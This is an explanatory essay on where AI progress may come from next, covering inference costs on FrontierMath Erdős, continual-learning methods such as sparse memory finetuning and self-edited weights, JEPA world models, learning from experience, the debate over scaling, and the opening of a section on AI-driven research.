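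Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models tested solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. The whole run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different software. It reports that Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

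Spending eleven times as much therefore solved two and a half times as many problems. The three additional problems cost about $67,000 each, counting failed attempts. The successful attempts were cheap by comparison, and each of the five solved problems had at least one solution that cost less than $620. Almost all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at the problems that Astra never solved.

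The extra money mattered for the three additional problems, because every solution to them cost more than $300, which exceeded the original budget. Repeated attempts also helped, since Astra solved two of the three only once in three attempts each. But it solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so whether the model could solve a problem at all mattered more than how many times it tried.

The scores probably understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because a proof may rely on known results that nobody has yet written in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026 with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. More elaborate software may not help much here. On a similar benchmark, an agent with helpers and a library of papers did no better than a basic one, whereas Astra did better with its adapter on ARC-AGI-3. A mathematical proof remains available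 to the model as a file, so less information may be lost as the model works.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The count alone doesn't show how much of the result was due to a better model and how much to more attempts.

### Whether the cost persists

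Ord concludes that further gains will depend mostly on longer reasoning, and that this makes progress more expensive in a lasting way. A company can spread the one-time cost of training a model over all its users, but if a better answer needs 100 times as many tokens, someone has to pay for those tokens every time.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often start out expensive, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level then falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Costs fall because smaller models learn from the output of larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. If costs fell tenfold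 a year, a job that costs $50,000 this year would cost $500 in two years.

Some of this fall may be illusory. Small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and models below some size may be too small for general work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped very fast, but that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run.

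The two positions are compatible because Epoch AI describes the price of an existing ability, while Ord describes the price of the next one. If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, an improvement that takes 100 times the inference compute falls to the old price in two to three years. Until then, only users with valuable problems can afford it.

Ord's worry also depends on what the extra tokens are for. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the cost of using a model with the cost of human labour. A model that spends ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long is no less economical. Costs become a limit only when the model spends more relative to a person doing the same work. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, in which spending grows with the size of the job,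 but it illustrates the argument with invented data. Measurements of cost per job over several generations of models would test this. Ord's exam scores can't, because an exam question stays the same size.

Even sustainable growth needs chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through very long inputs. The best models would then become more expensive, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones that quickly catch up. Supply is still large, however. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

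## Models that keep learning after release

Reasoning about a problem does not change a model's parameters, however long it takes. If a model spends two days working out how a company keeps its accounts, it starts the next session without that knowledge unless some software passes it on. Continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills, would remove this limit. Some researchers expect it to produce the next large jump in capability.

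### Why released models don't learn

Claude can seem to remember a user even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Software saves information from earlier chats in a database that the model can consult (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). The saved text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model also has to reread the same material for every request (Hernández-Lobato, 2026, *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*).

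Long contexts also take a lot of memory. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel uses Meta's Llama 3 70B as an example. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Newer designs compress this data, but it still grows with context length.

To see how a note differs from a change to the weights, suppose a toy model predicts delivery times with two weights. It starts with 2 days for every parcel and adds 3 days for parcels going overseas. A user then reports that overseas parcels now take 9 days.

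| | Weights | Domestic parcel | Overseas parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2 and 3 | 2 days | 5 days |
| With a note in the context | 2 and 3 | 2 days | 9 days, while the note is there |
| After training on the overseas parcel alone | 4 and 5 | 4 days | 9 days |
| After training on both kinds of parcel | 2 and 7 | 2 days | 9 days |

The model answers correctly with the note, but the note has to accompany every question. Ordinary training makes the correction permanent but splits the missing 4 days equally between the two weights that produced the prediction. As a result, the model now gets domestic parcels wrong, although nothing about them has changed.

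In a large network, nearly every weight contributes to many skills, so training on a narrow set of new material can damage many other skills at once. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer cites some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

The usual remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to mix old examples with the new ones. But the stock of old examples keeps growing, and a frontier model has been through several stages of training whose results all need protecting. Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs little computing power and works for modest changes, but the added weights can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge.

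Developers also have good reasons to keep a released model fixed. If it learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* adds that a safety test covers only the version tested, and a model that kept learning could soon be very different from it.

### Patel's argument for learning on the job

Patel thinks the next breakthrough will be models that learn from the work people give them. Because no simulator can reproduce much of that work, a model would have to learn it from a few real attempts. Training is bad at teaching models from so few examples. Patel roughly estimates that models in training need about a million times as many examples as people do to learn the same thing.

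Models learn much faster within a context than through training, and one correction is often enough, but only what they learn through training lasts. Patel's example of the slower method is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers. Its model learns continually from more than 400 million requests a day, but it uses them all to learn which edits programmers accept. No single company produces that much data about how its own projects fit together.

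He also thinks laboratories waste their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's compute goes to inference and says none of it currently improves the model, even though deployment reveals the model's typical mistakes on real work. This overstates the waste, because a developer can save conversations where users allow it and train the next model on them. But a user who corrects a model has to wait for the next one to benefit, and lessons that matter to only one company are likely to get lost.

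One technique he favours is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy has the full history of a long session in its context, and the student copy does not. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training program shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The technique needs no automatic check of the result, and it provides a correction at every token instead of one reward for a whole attempt. But the student can learn only what the teacher worked out within its context, so the model must already be good at in-context learning.

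Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its user's work and practises in them. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had played it for two hours. EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one, but a workplace is far harder to simulate than an Atari game.

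### Whether a longer context is enough

The opposing view is that models with long enough contexts don't need to change their weights. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts researchers because it is so interesting. He expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight, which engineers achieved without copying birds' flapping wings.

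People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so one test of this view is whether six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, would fit into a model's context window. Transcribed continuous speech takes roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, or 12 million in all, which is 6 to 12 times the size of the 1–2 million-token windows that several companies offer. Video takes about a million tokens an hour, so a recording of the employee's screen would need a billion. Text records of a job may therefore fit before long, but video will not without heavy compression.

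GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results support Lambert's view for shorter tasks. Software that kept the model's earlier reasoning raised its score sharply without changing its weights, so much of its apparent failure to learn from experience came from losing information between requests.

Notes can also lead models to bring up irrelevant details. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory leads it to end answers with irrelevant personal details, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 always mentioned an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The same essay predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 because newer models handle it better.

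Patel replies that some things can't be passed on in writing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next, and none of them learns to play. The analogy is convincing for skills that depend on practice, but much of what an employee learns, such as who approves which invoice, is easy to write down.

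An experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggests that training a model on new information and looking that information up in a database are both useful. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers invented elections, disasters and sports results for the years 2030 to 2035, so that the events could not be in any model's existing training data. Their method, Synapse, uses one model to write news articles, questions and sample answers about the events, then trains another model on them. After this training, Gemma 3 answered 79.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. Database lookup still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane.

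### Fast and slow memory

Google researchers have tried to build lasting memory into the network itself. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the rest of the model stays fixed. This is a form of test-time training, which means adjusting a model's weights while it works on a task.

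*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks hold recent information, and the slow ones hold knowledge that should last. The paper's test architecture, Hope, improved continual learning and long-context performance while remaining competitive as a general model. *Nested Learning* also argues that forgetting follows from compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more. If so, better methods can control what a model forgets but can't stop it from forgetting.

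In October 2026 the same group publicised a schedule for moving information from fast memory to slow, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. After a period of use, the model enters a "sleep" phase and takes no input. It first transfers what it has learned into unused parts of the network, so that the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. It then generates practice material that mixes subjects, filters it and trains on what remains.

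Google tested this by teaching a model to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another. The model forgot the earlier languages with ordinary finetuning (further training on new material) or in-context learning, but its performance on them hardly fell with the sleep method. The result is evidence against relying on context alone, although it comes from the method's inventors, and their mathematics test used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

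### Changing only a few weights

In the parcel example, the model would have avoided the mistake by changing only the overseas weight. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, do something similar in a language model. They replace one layer of the network with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. For each batch of new material, the training program gives every slot a score:

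score = share of this batch's reads × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pre-training text, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Lin and colleagues set B at 1,000. A slot that all 1,000 batches used may be needed for grammar, for example. It scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) is zero, so the program does not train it. A slot that only nine batches used has its share multiplied by 4.6. The program trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

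The team, mostly at Meta, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each reworded many times. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, by 71% with LoRA and by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned at least as many of the new facts. Part of this advantage came from the sparse method's simpler optimizer, which did not benefit the other two methods in the same way. When all three used the same optimizer, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

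The comparison at equal learning matters because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method on a half-billion-parameter model, trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions, and measured forgetting with general trivia questions.

| Method | Medical questions | General trivia |
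|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Sparse, with a new rule for choosing slots | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| Sparse, with Lin and colleagues' rule | 34.6% | 25.5% |

The sparse method again protected old knowledge, but it gained less than half as much as full finetuning. With the original rule for choosing slots, it learned almost nothing until the researchers also let the model adjust how strongly the memory affected its output. Gupta and colleagues added the memory to a finished model, while Lin and colleagues included it from the start of pre-training, which may explain much of the difference in their results. If so, a laboratory would need to plan for this kind of learning before training a model.

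Both experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and tested knowledge that fits into a short answer. Learning to run a project or recognise a bad plan may involve changes spread more widely across the weights.

### Models that edit themselves

Other researchers let the model decide what to learn. In SEAL, a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model writes its own training notes and trains on them. Mint reports that a model with a billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to over 70%.

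*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) goes further by changing a model without training it. The researchers gave an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a programming workspace. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes and edited the weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

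Liu's abstract says that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and that one of the three made no significant difference. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes repair a weakness in itself, but not that it can accumulate experience over months.

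### The predictions for 2026

According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general intelligence. In June 2025, Patel had written that nobody would overcome it within the next few years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic, saying in August that there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems".

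Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any laboratory had released a model that keeps updating its weights. In August, Pathways AI described continual learning as "entirely explicit", meaning it consisted of text files and the software that feeds them to the model. In October, Mint wrote that released models' weights stay fixed and that laboratories had yet to ship models that learn continually. Liu's November paper starts from the same premise. That month, Search Engine Journal wrote that Google's sleep method might reach products later.

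Douglas could claim partial success, because "satisfying" is vague and notes and long contexts did improve during the year. Laboratories may also have better methods that they haven't released. But with less than a month to go, his prediction looks wrong on the usual meaning of the term, in which the model itself improves through use. Even the small models in published experiments often learned too little or forgot too much, so safety concerns are probably not the only thing holding the laboratories back, contrary to what Mint's columnist suspects.

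### Who would gain

If models could learn on the job, experience from deployment would become a new input to progress that the usual accounting of compute and efficiency leaves out. Capability could then grow faster, although the ECI might miss part of the change because standard tests would not measure how well a model had learned one company's habits.

Who benefits most would depend on where the learning ends up. Patel expects a model to combine what it learns from all its users, so that every conversation improves it for everyone. The laboratory whose models do the most varied work would then have the best data, and its better model would attract more work. Competitors would find it harder to copy the leader quickly, because they can train on its model's answers but can't see the sessions the model learned from.

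This advantage might not keep growing. According to a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing new. If so, a company with ten times as many users would be only modestly ahead. A reader replied that many jobs involve a long tail of rare situations, in which case a larger user base would stay valuable for longer.

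Many customers won't want their knowledge shared. In Mint's example, a law firm's model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. The firm would be very unlikely to let a rival's model benefit from this. If each customer's learning stays in its own copy, the laboratory doesn't get a better general model, but it does get a loyal customer, because switching suppliers would mean training a new model from the firm's records. Developers of open-weight models could also do well, since a firm that holds the weights can update them on its own computers without sending confidential work to anyone.

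## New architectures and training objectives

Most of the memory designs described so far are still part of a Transformer that predicts the next token. Some researchers are making parts of the Transformer more efficient, and laboratories already use their work. Others want to replace next-token prediction because they think it cannot lead to human-level intelligence, no matter how much compute developers add.

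### Cheaper parts for the Transformer

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts designs split the feed-forward block into many small blocks and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the chips must still hold the whole model. In one study mentioned earlier, such a design cut training compute sevenfold.

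Attention takes a lot of computation on long inputs because the model ordinarily compares every token with every earlier one. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or 500 billion for a million tokens. Sparse attention first uses a quick test to pick out the earlier tokens that matter, then compares each token only with those. If it picks 2,048 tokens for each one, a million-token input needs about two billion full comparisons. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that its attention step ran up to nine times as fast as full attention on inputs of 64,000 tokens, with no overall loss on benchmarks.

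Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens instead of storing each one. It updates the summary with each new token, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the input. But a fixed-size summary can lose exact details, such as a phone number from hundreds of pages earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) therefore uses linear attention in three of every four layers and ordinary attention in the fourth. Moonshot reports that this cuts the memory needed for the context by up to 75% and makes generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

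Savings like these make long reasoning practical, but a developer can make each one only once. At nine index points per tenfold increase in compute, a sevenfold saving is worth seven to eight points, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace. Many developers have already made this saving. This fits the earlier finding that few past innovations mattered much.

### Predicting descriptions instead of tokens

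Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, accepts that predicting the next token works for language. His company, AMI Labs, calls the method "astonishingly successful" there in its launch statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026). The company argues that the method fails on data from cameras and other sensors because much of that data is unpredictable.

A language model can give each of 100,000 possible tokens a probability, but the possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list. If a ball may roll left or right, a network that must predict a single frame with the smallest average error does best by predicting a faint ball in both places. The network also has to draw every leaf on a tree, though the leaves' positions are unpredictable and usually irrelevant.

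LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the next frame, which can leave the leaves out. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built an unusually simple version with 15 million parameters. An encoder network turns each frame o into a short list of numbers z. A second network, the predictor, takes the current description and an action a, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the next description:

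z_t = encoder(o_t)

ẑ_(t+1) = predictor(z_t, a_t)

The training program then encodes the actual next frame and measures the squared distance between the two descriptions, ‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖². It adjusts both networks to reduce that distance.

Text prediction has a safeguard that this procedure lacks. The next word of a document is fixed, but here the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target. It can reduce the error to zero by describing every frame with the same numbers, which makes the model useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term:

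loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The program computes the penalty by projecting the descriptions of a batch of frames onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far their spread along each direction departs from a standard bell curve. Collapsed descriptions have no spread, so their penalty is large. The weight λ is the only setting that needs tuning, whereas the closest earlier method had six.

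Once trained, such a network is a world model, meaning that it predicts how an environment responds to actions. To plan, a program encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions inside the model and keeps the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. Maes and colleagues report that planning with their model was up to 48 times as fast as with a rival that uses about 200 times as many tokens per frame. They tested it on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position.

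### From internet video to a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, is the best-known test on real machines. The team first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. The training program hid patches of each video, and the model learned to predict the descriptions that a second copy of the encoder gave of those patches. The second copy's weights were a running average of the first's, which prevents collapse in practice, although theorists don't fully understand why.

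This model's training had not covered actions, so the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with the gripper's position in each frame. The video was not labelled to show which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then used the model to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. At each step, the program compared 800 candidate movements, refined the best of them over ten rounds, carried out the resulting movement and took a new camera image.

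The table gives average success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory. Octo is a robot model that imitates recorded demonstrations. Its developers trained it on more than a million, and the V-JEPA team then trained it further on the same robot dataset.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
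| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 trials, a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, but the advantage over Octo on most of the tasks is too large to be chance.

Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which bears more directly on LeCun's argument because it predicts pictures. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. At that rate, an 18-step pick-and-place job would take Cosmos more than an hour and V-JEPA 2 about five minutes, and Cosmos never completed one. The comparison favours LeCun's approach, but his own team ran it, and they say nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot.

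The robot skills were also narrow. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place, they had to supply pictures of intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup. Prediction errors build up over longer sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, so the model could not plan a long job by itself.

Newer versions fix some of the weaknesses. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) noticed in *V-JEPA 2.1* that the original training scored only the hidden patches, so the descriptions of visible patches contained little local detail. Scoring all patches improved that detail but made the model worse at recognising actions, which the team fixed by applying the training signal at several depths of the network. They report a 20% improvement in grasping with real robot arms. In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues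 (2026) replaced the second encoder with the bell-curve penalty and discarded 95% of the patches at random. Their models matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less training compute on identical data, though the tests covered only recognising objects and actions.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) found a more basic problem, a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models, and confirmed it in officially released models. A still frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving. To fix this, the paper represents position and motion separately, which also improved planning.

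These efficiency gains are substantial, and they come quickly because the field is young. None are in mathematics, programming or long written reasoning, which largely determine a model's place on the ECI. The closest attempt at language is VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it performs about as well as the best conventional two-billion-parameter models, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

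### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, has a different objection to language models. He thinks human knowledge will limit a system built on it. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* quotes him comparing human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one. He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue this in their 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises their prediction that future agents will learn for months or years from their own actions, and that this experience will far outgrow the stock of human data.

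Silver's strongest evidence dates from 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to the learning rule itself. Their program adjusted the rule according to how well a population of agents did with it. The resulting rule beat those designed by people on a standard set of Atari games.

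Games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of them. Most work has neither, and an agent that starts without human knowledge would almost never earn a reward on a hard task by chance. A world model might help, because an agent can check its predictions at every step, whether or not it succeeds at the task.

Silver and Sutton now seem to differ on how agents should get their experience. Silver's company plans to train its agents in simulated environments, according to City AM. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If the hypothesis is right, agents have to keep learning in the real world, where experience is slow to gather and mistakes can have serious consequences.

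Reasoning models are a compromise, since they start from human text and then learn from their own attempts. Their success supports Silver's view of reinforcement learning but also suggests that human data is a very good starting point.

### Neural networks with symbolic software

Neurosymbolic methods combine a neural network, which makes good guesses, with a program that follows exact rules. The best-known results come from DeepMind in 2024. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggested extra points and lines for a diagram, and a logic program worked out what followed. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. That summer an improved version and AlphaProof, a system that learned to write proofs in Lean, together scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal level.

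General language models overtook systems that pair a language model with symbolic software within a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with proofs in ordinary language and no formal checker. Symbolic software is still useful, mainly as a tool for language models and a source of rewards in their training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its proofs of Erdős's conjectures in Lean. The combination works well, but it no longer looks like an alternative to large language models.

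### Whether scaling is enough

In a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ilya Sutskever argued that the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was over. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and said "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to improve models but not transform them. He thought the fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people. They excel on tests, yet may reintroduce one bug in a program while fixing another.

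Driving illustrates the gap. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours for a licence, while the system in Waymo's cars has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 100,000 times the learner's practice time. The comparison leaves out the some 15 years the learner has spent watching how objects and people move.

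"We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, and he still considered them a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He has long argued that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text used to train a large model. Two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours comes to some 10¹⁴ bytes. He has also long argued that errors compound, as in the 20-step job described earlier. If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of taking an answer off course, a 10,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a million-token answer practically never does.

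Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less certain. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he put the odds that scaling existing methods would be enough for general intelligence at about fifty-fifty, and said DeepMind divided its resources about equally between scaling and new ideas. That split is a sensible hedge for a company that can afford both, but it is little evidence of which will work.

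Results since then have most weakened LeCun's argument about errors. Reasoning models notice many of their own mistakes and go back to fix them, so the errors are neither independent nor final. Astra worked for 15 hours on a successful proof, and Claude Fable 5.2 directed other agents for eight days. LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models answered such questions correctly soon afterwards. His argument about physical skill has held up better, because language models have not produced a robot that learns household work as quickly as a person.

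Sutskever's claim is partly right. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which came from research, brought more progress after 2024 than larger pre-training runs did. But the index kept rising at 14 points a year for most of the year after his interview, without any publicly known replacement for the methods he considered exhausted. Astra also worked out the rules of many unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the claim that models can't cope with anything new. Scaling in the broad sense, including reinforcement learning, has done better than its critics expected. The weakness Sutskever described remains, however. None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's real work met the standard of an employee, and released models still don't retain what they learn from their mistakes.

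### The companies built on these bets

Investors have put billions of dollars into the alternatives. The figures for AMI Labs and World Labs come from Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and those for Ineffable Intelligence from City AM.

| Company | Founder | Approach | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | JEPA world models | $1.03 billion at a value of $3.5 billion before the investment |
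| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion at a value of $5.1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate 3D scenes | $1 billion in its latest round |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed | about $3 billion by April 2025, at a value of $32 billion |

LeMagIT noted that AMI Labs had no product or research of its own when it launched in March 2026. Since then, three people affiliated with it, including LeCun, have co-written *LeVJEPA*. In September Michael Rabbat, its head of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Ineffable has so far announced mainly plans and staff. Its recruits include Oh, who worked on the self-discovered learning rule (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable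 Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutskever's company has published no results and has not described its method. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, has also left to found Core Automation, and The Decoder reports that he considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces.

World Labs has released the most, but its work departs least from current methods. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates up to a minute of video from a chosen camera path. The model is a Transformer, and it generates the pictures that LeCun thinks a model should not have to predict. The company also says it improves with more training compute. A breakthrough in world models could therefore be another success for scaling.

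A billion dollars is enough to test an idea but not to train at the largest scale for long, because a single hundred-day run at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.9 billion by the earlier estimate. A start-up whose method works will need a richer partner or have to compete with richer companies that copy it. Google has already invested in Ineffable, and Transformer notes that DeepMind is building large world models itself.

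### What an inflection would look like

Even an invention as important as the Transformer might be hard to recognise from the slope of the index. Suppose a successor's advantage over the Transformer grows with training compute (C) as C^0.33, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. If training compute grows 5× a year, the successor would multiply efficiency by a further 1.7 each year, adding about two index points a year to the recent 14. Any advantage it already had when laboratories adopted it would appear only as a single jump.

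The earliest convincing evidence would come from training experiments. A laboratory would train the new design and the old one on the same data with several amounts of compute, spanning perhaps a thousandfold range, and find that the new one improves more with each increase in compute. Showing that the new design needs much less compute at a single scale would not be enough. Confirmation would take several released models, from more than one developer, that beat the old trend by a growing margin for a year or so.

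The ECI wouldn't capture an acceleration in robotics, because its benchmarks don't involve physical work. A suitable measure would be a physical version of METR's time horizon, based on the longest job a robot can finish in an unfamiliar building from a spoken instruction, without pictures of the intermediate steps. V-JEPA 2 would score a few minutes at most. The key evidence for Silver's approach would be an agent that keeps improving for months without new human data in a field such as chemistry, which has no exact simulator.

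## AI systems that speed up AI research

Human researchers came up with nearly all the methods described so far and decided which ones to test. AI models now do a growing part of this work. If that makes research faster, every other candidate for the next jump could arrive sooner, including better training data, more efficient attention and new forms of memory.

AI researchers work in a cycle in which they come up with an idea, write code to test it, run the code on a cluster of chips, interpret the results and pick the next idea. Models can help at each step. Suppose a model rewrites part of the training software so that it runs 10% faster. The same chips can then train a slightly better model, which may find the next 10% speedup sooner. When AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster, researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement.

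In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still far behind them at choosing goals. Anthropic considers this weakness in choosing goals to be what separates current AI from a system that could design its own successor.

### When one improvement pays for the next

Whether the loop can drive itself depends on how much research each further gain takes. A simple model assumes

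A = K^r

A is algorithmic efficiency and K is the total research effort so far. The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when K doubles. r may be small, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

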